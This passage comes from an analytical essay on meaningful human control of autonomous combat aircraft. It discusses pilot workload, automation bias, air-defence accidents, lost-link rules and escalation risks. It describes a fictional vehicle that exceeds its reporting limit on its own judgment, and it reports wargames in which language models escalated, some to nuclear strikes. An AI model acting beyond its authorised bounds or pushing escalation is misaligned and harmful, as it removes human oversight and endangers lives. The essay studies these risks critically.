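The track order is much like the torpedo, and the area order is like the mine. The order "Protect the tanker" is like the uncrewed vessel if it lets software decide what counts as a threat.

van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off between deciding in advance, which gives people more time to think, and deciding at the time, which gives them better information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping a way to adjust them later. They also let eight soldiers try out a search-and-rescue mission with robots in virtual reality. Several participants valued control but didn't want to approve many of a robot's actions one by one, which encouraged the team to consider more advance decisions. The sample was tiny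 and the robots were unarmed, so this says little about weapons.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) bases a procedure for meaningful human control on the advance care directive, which records what treatment a patient would want if no longer able to decide. An advance *control* directive would record what an autonomous system may do in future situations that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for people to follow. Before signing one, commanders would work with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down fast engagements so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people stayed alert.

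The medical comparison helps because a directive puts the decision in writing and identifies who made it. But it is imperfect. Unlike a patient, who decides about their own body, a commander decides about other people, some of whom are trying to create situations the commander didn't foresee. A doctor or relative can also interpret a patient's wishes at the bedside, while a weapon without a communications link has only its software.

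In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" implies micromanagement, which is slow and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They propose extending mission command to machines that act within certified bounds.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards. They regard the vehicle's decision as the initiative expected of a good subordinate.

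It would be a bad model for a weapon. An uncrewed aircraft under the area order might lose its link and decide that protecting the tanker justifies shooting at a fighter 53 km away. The commander could approve the shot later but couldn't undo it. The story also can't show that software understands a commander's intent, because the vehicle's understanding was written into the plot. Devitt's directive is safer because it lists permitted actions in advance, although it too is only a proposal.

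Both proposals need a test for whether an old decision still applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini take a useful one from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not happen without the order. Let S be the set of situations for which the commander approved an attack. The advance decision covers a shot only if the actual situation belongs to S and the software recognises this correctly. That leads to five practical conditions:

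1. The order describes the target in terms the software can measure reliably, with little left to interpret.
2. The person who gave the order understood the software and could foresee this kind of situation.
3. The facts behind the order still hold at release. The war is still on, the target is still a threat and no airliner has entered the area.
4. If the software can't confirm that the situation is covered, it holds fire instead of improvising.
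5. The order expires before the facts are likely to have changed.

The fifth condition allows a rough calculation. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 per cent chance of something happening that would make the pilot withdraw the order. The chance that the pilot would still want the order to stand is then about 95 per cent after five minutes (0.99⁵) and about 55 per cent after an hour (0.99⁶⁰).

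The track order can meet all five conditions, even if the link fails ten seconds after the pilot gives the order. An area order could meet them in a declared war, over an empty stretch of sea, for a few minutes. It can't meet them during a tense peace, because whether the shot is legal then depends on what the other crews intend, which nobody can describe in advance in terms a radar can measure. So a person can make a tactical decision early, but only if it is specific. Strategic decisions, such as whether to fight at all, are too general to settle whether a particular aircraft is a lawful target.

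### Objections

Critics have always called the phrase "meaningful human control" vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" marks a need for states to work out what control they require, and that requiring weapons to comply with the law is no clearer while terms like "attack" remain unsettled. That reply was fair in 2016, but the problem has since become disagreement more than vagueness. An area order that Roff and Moyes would forbid could be acceptable under Umbrello's account, so an air force that promises meaningful human control should say whose version it means.

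Others object that strict versions amount to a ban, even on existing weapons. The 2014 standard of full awareness and rapid abort would rule out many ordinary missiles. Exceptions like those Amoroso and Tamburrini propose answer part of this objection. A more basic reply is that loss of control comes in degrees, so a standard that accepts a radar-guided missile needn't accept Israel's Harpy NG, which searches for and attacks enemy radars. A missile fired from 30 km away may be impossible to recall for several seconds, within a small area of sky, while the Harpy can search an area for up to nine hours.

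Distributing control among many people may leave nobody with enough of it. One investigation of the 1994 helicopter accident found 130 human errors that contributed to it. Some outcomes also correspond to nobody's decision. If software replaces track 2 with track 3 because of a limit on its input data, neither the engineer nor the pilot chose track 3. Hepworth and colleagues overlook such cases when they argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Horowitz and Scharre argue more convincingly that people may rely on one another if each is responsible for a definite decision and doesn't trust the others blindly. An air force can check this by writing the responsible person's name beside every decision in the kill chain, and distributed control fails wherever nobody is responsible for one.

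A person can control a weapon without exercising any judgment. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and a weapon fires each time. The person has control in one sense, since nothing happens unless they press, but they know nothing about the target and weigh no reasons. Conversely, a commander may think hard about an area order the night before but have no power to stop the aircraft the next day.

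US policy requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but not human control of each engagement. The careful commander might meet that standard, but the person with the button would not. Most accounts of meaningful control require both an informed decision and the power to act on it. Control is easier to verify than judgment because testers can see whether the aircraft stops when someone tells it to. To find out whether a pilot exercised judgment, they would need to know what the pilot considered and whether a different picture on the screen would have changed the decision.

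### What each account demands

Not every account is organised by phase of flight, so some entries are inferences from its general conditions.

| Account | Before flight | During flight | At weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Planners know the target area and the weapon's effects | The operator learns why the system suggests a target | A person takes a positive step and answers for it |
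| ICRAC | No separate demand | Full awareness of the target area and any changes | Time to deliberate and a means to stop the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Testing, sound design and training | Enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful | A conscious decision to use the weapon, though not always for each target |
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Current information and a chance to intervene | A human order for each attack |
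| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A system that responds to moral reasons, and a person who understands it | Behaviour that changes when morally relevant facts change | No separate human act if both conditions hold |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Training, understandable software and internationally agreed exceptions | Awareness of the situation and of the software's reasons | A person chooses the target, unless an exception permits approval or veto |
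| Ekelhof | Aims, rules, targets and limits set by the responsible staff | Further decisions by the people with the relevant information | Depends on what earlier stages have settled |
| Umbrello | Sound military planning and a design that meets tracking and tracing | Behaviour that stays within the plan and responds to reasons | No separate human act if both tiers work |
| Cummings | A certified target and a weapon proven better than people | Adaptation to changing conditions under the rules of engagement | No separate human act |
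| van Diggelen and colleagues | As many moral decisions as possible | A way for people to adjust those decisions | The machine carries out a human decision without reinterpreting it |
| Devitt | Trials, simulations and a written directive | Action within the directive | No new human decision if the directive covers the case |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Certified software, a stated intent and limits | Reports, and requests for guidance outside the limits | Delegable within the commander's intent |

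## Time, attention and lost links

Accounts of meaningful human control differ on when a person has to decide, but anyone who decides during the flight needs time and attention. The tanker's pilot has little of either, and jamming may cut the link to the uncrewed aircraft before the pilot has decided.

### How long the pilot has

The 80 seconds assumed so far depend on fighters that fly at 900 km/h. If the fighters are faster and the tanker is flying towards them, so that the distance shrinks by 600 metres a second, the 60 km gap closes in 100 seconds. Suppose also that the pilot needs 15 seconds per track to look at its height, speed and course, compare it with the airliner route, check whether the aircraft answered the radio challenge, and decide. Four tracks take 60 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds to choose weapons, give the order and notice any mistake.

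Even this is generous, because the fighters don't have to reach the tanker. With missiles that reach 40 km, they can shoot after 33 seconds, when the pilot has reviewed only two of the four tracks. If the fighters fly at the original, slower speed, the pilot can finish reviewing all four tracks 20 seconds before they can fire. But if an uncrewed aircraft's missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, it has to be launched by the 50th second to hit a fighter before the fighters can fire, and at that point the pilot is still reviewing the fourth track.

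The result depends heavily on the assumed 15 seconds per track. At five seconds a track, the pilot would finish in 20 seconds but see less. The pilot could also review the four tracks as a group, since fighters often fly together. That would save 45 seconds, but the pilot would then judge an airliner that had strayed among them by the aircraft around it.

### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

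Similar arithmetic limits the number of uncrewed aircraft that one pilot can manage, which robotics researchers call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it back on course. A common version of the formula is:

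fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention, the pilot can attend to four others before returning to it. The fan-out, or number of aircraft one pilot can manage, is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5.

This assumes that the pilot turns to each aircraft the moment it needs help and understands its situation at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that aircraft spend waiting for the operator, who may be busy with another aircraft or may not yet have noticed or understood that something has changed. If these waits add 15 seconds to the interaction time, the fan-out in the example falls to three (60/30 + 1).

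In one simulation, including the time aircraft spent waiting for human input cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The cut was still 36 per cent in a highly automated version that used management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator objects. Operators therefore still need to understand what the aircraft are doing, even when they have fewer actions to approve.

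Neglect time also varies greatly with the task. In The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, Major General Scott Jobe says a fighter pilot can already order a drone to "fly formation off me" through a simple interface. If such an aircraft needed five seconds of attention every ten minutes, one pilot could lead 121 of them by the formula. If the same aircraft were asking for permission to fire, each might need 15 seconds of attention after only 15 seconds alone, and the fan-out would be two. An air force that sizes the group for the workload in transit will give the pilot too many aircraft to manage in combat.

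The formula also uses averages, but the demands of air combat come in bursts. If four requests arrive together and each takes 15 seconds, the last one waits 45 seconds before the pilot looks at it. The escorts aren't independent, because sending one after track 2 changes what the others should do. The pilot also has to fly a fighter, which takes attention that a robot operator at a desk can give to the robots.

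Neglect time is hard to measure. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because they mix what a robot can do with how its operator behaves. If an uncrewed aircraft goes two minutes without an order, it may be working well without one, or the pilot may have forgotten it. Most importantly, fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, but not how well that person judges the targets the machines propose.

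In experiments, the number of robots one person can control depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found performance in a simulated search levelled off at about eight robots, but its own experiments found tasks with no such limit. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. One person can evidently supervise 100 machines, but it is much less likely that anyone could make 100 careful decisions about whom to attack.

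*Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a simulator study, comes closer to military flying. A mission commander protected a convoy with three semi-autonomous drones that scanned for missiles. The commander watched three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table, checked how well the drones' operators were making decisions, and coordinated with an air strike team that destroyed the threats. The three operators were simulated by computer and gave the commander one more layer of help than the tanker's pilot has. The commander also wasn't flying an aircraft, so the study is a better model for a crew aboard a large radar aircraft than for the pilot of a single-seat fighter.

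Tests with fighter pilots have involved few drones. In the July 2025 exercise at Eglin, each pilot directed two XQ-58As. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System* reports that the arrangement was meant to reduce pilots' workload, but gives no measurements. Workload might fall if the drones took over jobs the pilot already had, such as searching with radar. But directing them is a new job, and the exercise can't show whether a pilot could manage four drones while checking identities near an airliner route.

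### Whether the pilot checks the software

A pilot who has 15 seconds to assess a track may not check the software's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than it deserves. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

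People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the cases where they had the chance. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to accept a machine's answer. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people got an average of 2.65 out of five right, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice, more than a trained pilot would have.

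In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They analysed the easier pictures, on which a careful person could check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

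The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 is 524), so they seem to include cases in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

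If a pilot resembled the cadets, he or she would accept about one wrong proposal in twelve. That would be a useful safeguard, but the pilot's task is harder. The cadets could check the advice against a picture, while a pilot fighting beyond visual range sees a symbol based on the same radar data the software used. The harder pictures, with part of the aircraft hidden, are closer to that situation, but the analysis excluded them because nobody could verify the answer. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice swapped labels because the software raised no alert.

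Better software may not make the pilot more vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A pilot who has seen 200 correct identifications has little reason to study the next one closely. Hobbs and Li write that people tend to trust automation too much at first, lose that trust quickly after an error, and may rely on it more when they have too much to do. So the pilot is likely to check the software's work least when all four tracks need attention at once.

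DARPA has tried to measure in flight whether pilots trust software to conduct a dogfight while they work on the wider battle. Test pilots flew in L-29s, two-seat training jets that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors to record the pilot's physical responses. A simulator event followed in January 2023, with further flights planned in the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the design of the tests but gives no results.

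This test is more relevant to combat aircraft than a survey because of who took part and how the work was divided. But it concerned trust in manoeuvring, and a pilot may reasonably trust software to fly but not to identify a target. A pilot may also be calm without being well informed. To find out whether trust is justified, testers have to make the software fail in some runs and see whether the pilot notices.

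### What happened with air defence systems

Air defence crews have faced the pilot's problem in real wars for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines several accidents, including two involving the US Army's Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's software classifies tracks from their flight profiles and other characteristics, then displays them as symbols.

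In March 2003 the Patriot air defense system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Less than two weeks later Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents. A third battery locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it.

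The Patriot crew had a minute, about as long as the tanker's pilot has for all four tracks, and it didn't help them much. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Army knew both the classification and the friend-or-foe equipment could fail, but the crews hadn't learned enough about these weaknesses to question what they saw.

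Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the performance of software from 2003 doesn't show how often a modern program will misidentify a fighter. The operators' difficulties are more relevant to CCAs. A fighter pilot controlling a CCA would also judge a symbol on a screen, under time pressure, with software that is usually right. Patriot operators often had too little to do and lost their vigilance. A fighter pilot is more likely to have too much to do, but either condition can stop a person from noticing a mistake.

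More time doesn't always prevent such accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, about four minutes after it had appeared on radar. The ship's combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know this, and he received a false report that the airliner was descending. The captain of a nearby frigate had the same radar data and thought the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, because the combat system had identified the airliner correctly and the crew overrode it. Simply training pilots to be more suspicious of software could therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them.

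Bode and Watts also catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states, recording how quickly each could respond and how its automation had changed. When operating automatically, several short-range systems can engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have reduced the operator's role so much that human control means very little in some decisions. They want operators to understand how the system chooses targets and the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's assessment.

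This evidence is stronger on what these machines can do than on how crews normally use them. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and the rules under which crews operate are mostly secret. Because the cases studied are all accidents, they can't show how often a person prevented one. The six-second systems mainly defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and an air battle that starts at 60 km allows more time. Still, these systems show that a law or policy can require a human decision without ensuring that the person thinks it through. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, said that such a requirement could amount to little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

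### When jamming cuts the link

All this assumes that the pilot's decision reaches the aircraft. If jamming cuts the link, the aircraft needs a rule that somebody has chosen beforehand. Suppose the pilot marks the four tracks as hostile and orders an attack in the 60th second. The link fails five seconds later, and the aircraft reaches its firing position in the 75th second.

| What the aircraft does | Human decision it relies on | Age of that decision in the 75th second |
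|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | A planner accepted that the tanker might lose an escort | Hours |
| Stays but holds fire | A planner ruled out shots without a link | Hours |
| Continues the approved attack | The pilot judged these tracks hostile | 15 seconds |
| Defends itself | A commander defined what counts as an attack on the aircraft | Hours or weeks |
| Continues the mission | A pilot or planner described the targets it may attack | Minutes or hours |

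Every option for handling a lost link moves the decision to an earlier time. Even returning home is a decision, because somebody accepted before take-off that it might leave the tanker undefended.

Going home or holding fire prevents a mistaken shot by an aircraft that nobody can supervise. It also lets an enemy disarm the escorts with a jammer, which is cheaper than shooting them down. Holding fire preserves more of an escort's value than going home, because an aircraft that stays can still distract the fighters or get between them and the tanker. But if the escorts are there mainly to shoot, an enemy who knows the rule will start every attack by jamming them.

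Continuing an approved attack is the easiest exception to defend, because the pilot has just looked at the target. In 15 seconds, a target fighter flying at 900 km/h travels less than 4 km, and its crew's intentions are unlikely to have changed much. The hard parts are deciding when the approval is too old and making sure the aircraft abandons the attack if it loses the track and finds another nearby.

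Self-defence is harder to justify for an uncrewed aircraft than for a crewed one, since nobody aboard will die. The aircraft can dodge, release decoys or accept the risk of being hit. Jobe considers new ways of managing risk one of the attractions of CCA, and the first step could be to accept the loss of an aircraft when its attacker's identity is uncertain. A commander might still let an escort shoot back in open war, because each one lost leaves the tanker's crew more exposed. But if the rule treats a radar pointed at the escort as an attack, the escort may fire at a fighter whose crew were only testing its reactions.

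Continuing the mission after losing the link keeps the most combat power and requires the most from the software. *GURU* reports that DARPA's CODE programme let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. This is evidence that a team of aircraft can keep working without a link, but not that it can choose targets well. An enemy may jam GPS and the communications link together. An aircraft with only a rough estimate of its position can't reliably obey a limit such as "within 50 km of the tanker", and without a link no one can correct it.

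In its public accounts of the 2026 CCA tests, the Air Force doesn't specify which of these rules its aircraft will follow. Suppliers have an obvious interest in the last one. According to Army Recognition, one aim of mission software like Shield AI's Hivemind is to keep uncrewed aircraft effective when communications degrade.

Jamming also tends to weaken a link before breaking it. The pilot may order an aircraft to stop without knowing whether the order arrived, or see a picture that is ten seconds old. The rule has to define how long a silence counts as a lost link. If the limit is one second, brief interference will keep disarming the escorts. If it is 20 seconds, the aircraft may spend a quarter of the 80-second fight acting as though someone were still watching.

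A human crew can fail in the same position. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran after mistaking it for a cruise missile. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts cite, the operator tried to get approval from superiors but couldn't reach them because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and had about ten seconds to decide. A firm rule against firing without contact would have saved the airliner, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through.

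### Approving in advance or slowing down

One response to the shortage of time is for people to approve classes of action before the fight. Some classes could meet the strict conditions for a valid advance decision. A commander might let the escorts shoot down any missile heading for the tanker, because a missile has no crew and there is no time to discuss it. The pilot could then give the full 60 seconds to the four aircraft.

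A mistake in a rule set in advance affects every engagement the rule covers. The Patriot's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile was in effect such a rule, and the people who wrote it weren't there when a Tornado jet fit it. A pilot who sees each track separately at least has a chance to notice that one looks odd.

Advance approval can also leave the pilot less able to handle exceptions. Between the two Gulf wars, the US Army became so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it reduced crews' training and experience, according to Bode and Watts. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was 22 and fresh out of training. A pilot who deals only with the cases software can't handle will get the hardest ones and little practice on the rest. Cummings and Mitchell found that management by exception still takes attention, so the pilot can't safely use all the time it saves to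 direct more aircraft.

The other response is to slow or narrow the mission so that the pilot can exercise the control the air force has promised. If the tanker orbits 30 km farther back while the escorts stay where they are, fighters flying at 900 km/h need two more minutes to reach it, but every aircraft that comes to refuel has to fly an extra 60 km round trip. The air force could also move the tanker away from the airliner route, forbid shots until someone has made a visual check, or put a second person in charge of the uncrewed aircraft. Each measure reduces range or surprise, or requires more personnel.

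After the friendly-fire incidents, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the Air Force before every engagement. This was meant to protect friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for approval, and Hawley wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". An air force that applied the same rule to the tanker's escorts might avoid shooting down an airliner but lose the tanker. It would do better to require the extra approval only for targets that may have people aboard, and to let crews act at once against missiles.

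Pilots can slow down to review a decision only as far as the enemy allows. Narrowing the pilot's job is more dependable, and the simplest way is to give each pilot fewer aircraft. But this requires more pilots. Directing 500 CCA at once would take 125 pilots with four aircraft each or 250 with two, and the Air Force is buying CCA partly because crewed fighters are scarce.

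## Where the division between strategic and tactical decisions fails

The proposal that people make strategic decisions and machines make tactical ones depends on keeping the two separate, but a single engagement can create a crisis for a head of government. Even if a pilot directs only two uncrewed aircraft and has time to study every track, one wrong shot can turn a tense peace into a war. Software can also influence strategy without firing a weapon, by doing the staff work on which commanders and governments base their decisions.

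### Three shootdowns

On 1 September 1983 Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, strayed into Soviet airspace after its crew made a navigational error. Soviet officers had been following an American reconnaissance aircraft off the Kamchatka peninsula that night and mistook the airliner for another. As it crossed Sakhalin island, General Anatoly Kornukov pressed for an attack before it got away over the sea. His superior, General Valery Kamensky, asked whether it might be a civilian aircraft. Kornukov dismissed the idea because the aircraft had flown over Kamchatka without identifying itself.

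Gennady Osipovich, the pilot of the Su-15 interceptor, saw the aircraft's flashing lights. Years later he said he had also seen two rows of windows, but he hadn't described them to his controllers and they hadn't asked. He fired, and all 269 people aboard died. President Reagan called it a crime against humanity, and the already poor relations between the two nuclear powers got worse. In 1984 states agreed to amend the main treaty on civil aviation to expressly bar the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

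Senior officers controlled this engagement closely, but this did not help, because they were judging a radar track while the best evidence was visible from Osipovich's cockpit. Software with a camera could have reported the plane's windows without being asked, but if it had applied the officers' criteria, it would have recommended the same shot.

The decision to fire on Iran Air 655 in 1988 belonged to the commander on the spot, Captain William Rogers of the USS Vincennes, who could act in self-defence without asking Washington. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the US Navy had since made clear to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. His crew's radio warnings went unanswered,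 and he was wrongly told that the aircraft was descending.

The UN Security Council expressed its distress at the 290 deaths, and in 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown. Some historians think the attack helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, a captain's mistake helped end the war, so it can be hard to predict even whether a tactical mistake will prolong a war or shorten it.

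Rogers had the freedom that mission command recommends, and the memory of the Stark gave him a reason to fire early. An air force could easily give its software the same bias by copying a rule meant for crewed ships. An autonomous escort can wait longer than Rogers could, because it has nobody aboard.

The third case is the closest precedent for an area order. On 24 November 2015 Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey said it had warned the crew ten times in five minutes and that the bomber had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Russia denied that the bomber had entered Turkish airspace. Seventeen seconds is too short to consult a cabinet, and Turkey relied on rules of engagement it had changed in 2012, after Syria shot down a Turkish jet. Under those rules, military aircraft approaching from Syria counted as threats.

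Ahmet Davutoğlu, the prime minister, said he had given the order to shoot himself, but after the failed coup of 2016 some Turkish officials blamed the pilots. President Erdoğan said soon after the shootdown that Turkey might have acted differently if it had known the aircraft was Russian. One of the bomber's two crew died, as did a Russian marine sent to rescue them. Russia stopped charter flights to Turkey, banned many Turkish foods and sent S-400 air defence missiles to its base in Syria. Relations began to recover only seven months later, after Erdoğan wrote to express regret.

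Here the government had made the strategic decision in advance by setting a rule, in line with the division, and pilots carried it out. Software would have applied the rule at least as reliably. The rule still led to a clash with a nuclear power, because it depended on where an aircraft came from and Russia had joined the war in Syria two months earlier.

People made all these decisions, so the cases can't show that software would have done worse. It might have done better on the Vincennes, whose combat system had recorded that the airliner was climbing. The cases also leave out the many interceptions in which a pilot looked, doubted and held fire. But a program's mistake could recur in every escort that runs it, and so could destroy more than the one aircraft Osipovich shot down.

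An air force can't reserve the strategically important engagements for senior officers, because nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. But it can identify the riskiest situations, such as any shot in peacetime, or any shot at an aircraft that might be civilian or belong to a country outside the war. It could program its software to hold fire in those situations until a person has looked at the particular aircraft. Turkey's rule would have needed such an exception as soon as Russian aircraft arrived.

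### Does autonomy make escalation more likely?

There is little direct evidence because no autonomous combat aircraft has yet caused an international crisis, so researchers have used wargames. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published a game about a future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, in which autonomous systems were common. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they changed it partly to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

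This suggests how the pilot's job could take on strategic meaning. If the tanker's escorts switch from asking permission to firing at will, the other side may see the change as preparation for war, if it can detect it. But a single game is better for identifying possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. The players also knew the experiment was about autonomy, which may have made them more willing to try using it.

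The best counter-argument is that losing an uncrewed aircraft is less provocative than losing a pilot. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested this by running the same simulated crisis with different groups of national security professionals. The enemy shot down a drone in some groups' version and a crewed aircraft in others'. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less severely.

This result is consistent with what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

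Uncrewed aircraft could therefore make some crises safer, because the tanker's pilot could lose an escort without having to shoot back. But a government may also send them on provocative missions that it wouldn't give to a pilot, and its opponent may be more willing to shoot at them. Most importantly, the restraint applies only to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, not to the shots it fires. If an escort kills the crew of a fighter that was only testing reactions, the fact that nobody was aboard the escort gives the crew's government little reason for restraint.

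Other wargames have tested software as the strategist. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight imaginary countries in 14-turn simulations. All five models escalated in some games, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few games included nuclear strikes. Kenneth Payne, who had argued that machines were bad at strategy, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models and published the results in 2026. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever surrendered.

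The models in these games faced no real losses and may have been imitating dramatic crises from their training texts, so the percentages are poor forecasts. They matter more for a headquarters that uses a model to suggest options than for the program that flies an escort aircraft. A model that tends to recommend escalation can influence a government's decision even if a person makes it.

### Nuclear-capable aircraft

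Some military aircraft can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. The F-35A is certified to carry a nuclear bomb, and the US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so that it could in principle fly without a crew. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement of principle included no means of checking compliance. The following month a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

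These commitments cover a nuclear launch but not a conventional attack on a nuclear-capable aircraft, which could also start a nuclear crisis. An escort's software may be able to identify a bomber's model on radar but not what it is carrying. If several escorts shoot down such bombers in one afternoon, the country that lost them may fear that someone is trying to disarm it.

Human judgement has prevented at least one possible disaster of this kind. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Korean airliner's destruction, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the reports false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He based this on his understanding of what an attacker would want, which the warning system had no data about.

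### Roff's strategic robot problem

In the shootdowns, a low-level decision had high-level effects. Heather Roff is concerned with machines that make the high-level decisions themselves. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), she argues that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on whether they can spare civilians and too little on how armed forces arrive at their targets. She considers making target lists inherently strategic, and argues that a machine that makes them undermines the existing structure of command and, in her stronger terms, leaves people redundant.

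The argument depends on the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's distinction, reported in CASTAC (2018), between generating a targeting decision and executing one. An uncrewed aircraft that attacks track 2 because a pilot marked it is executing a decision, while a program that ranks an enemy's airbases by how much their loss would hurt the enemy is generating one. Most of that ranking work is operational under the levels of war, because it connects a campaign's aims to particular attacks. Roff can still be right about its importance if people higher in the chain of command have left the main choices open.

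NATO's procedure is a good test because its steps are public. Before it begins, the alliance's political council approves broad target sets, such as air defences or military supplies. The commander of the operation turns political guidance into objectives, and the staff then look for targets that would serve them. Ekelhof (2018), who attended targeting courses and exercises and talked with more than fifty practitioners, divides this target development into five functions in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. Sari (2026) describes how much of the work software already does in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

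| Function | What the staff must settle | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | What the enemy depends on and where it is vulnerable | Finding and classifying objects in video, satellite images and other data |
| Vetting | Whether the intelligence is right | Less, because judging a source's credibility is hard to reduce to rules |
| Validation | Whether an attack would be lawful, useful and politically acceptable | Checking a proposal against several sources of data |
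| Nomination | Which targets to put forward | Suggesting candidates that match a known profile |
| Prioritisation | Which targets matter most | Ranking them, according to published reports |

Analysis fits Roff's description best. It can take months, because staff have to understand how the parts of an enemy's system depend on one another. In Ekelhof's example, bombing an oil refinery might cut off an air force's fuel, but it might also start a huge fire, endanger people nearby and leave the winning side to pay for rebuilding it. If a program ranked targets only by how many enemy flights each attack would prevent, the refinery could come first. Somebody would have to tell the program what the country should look like after the war, which is a strategic judgement.

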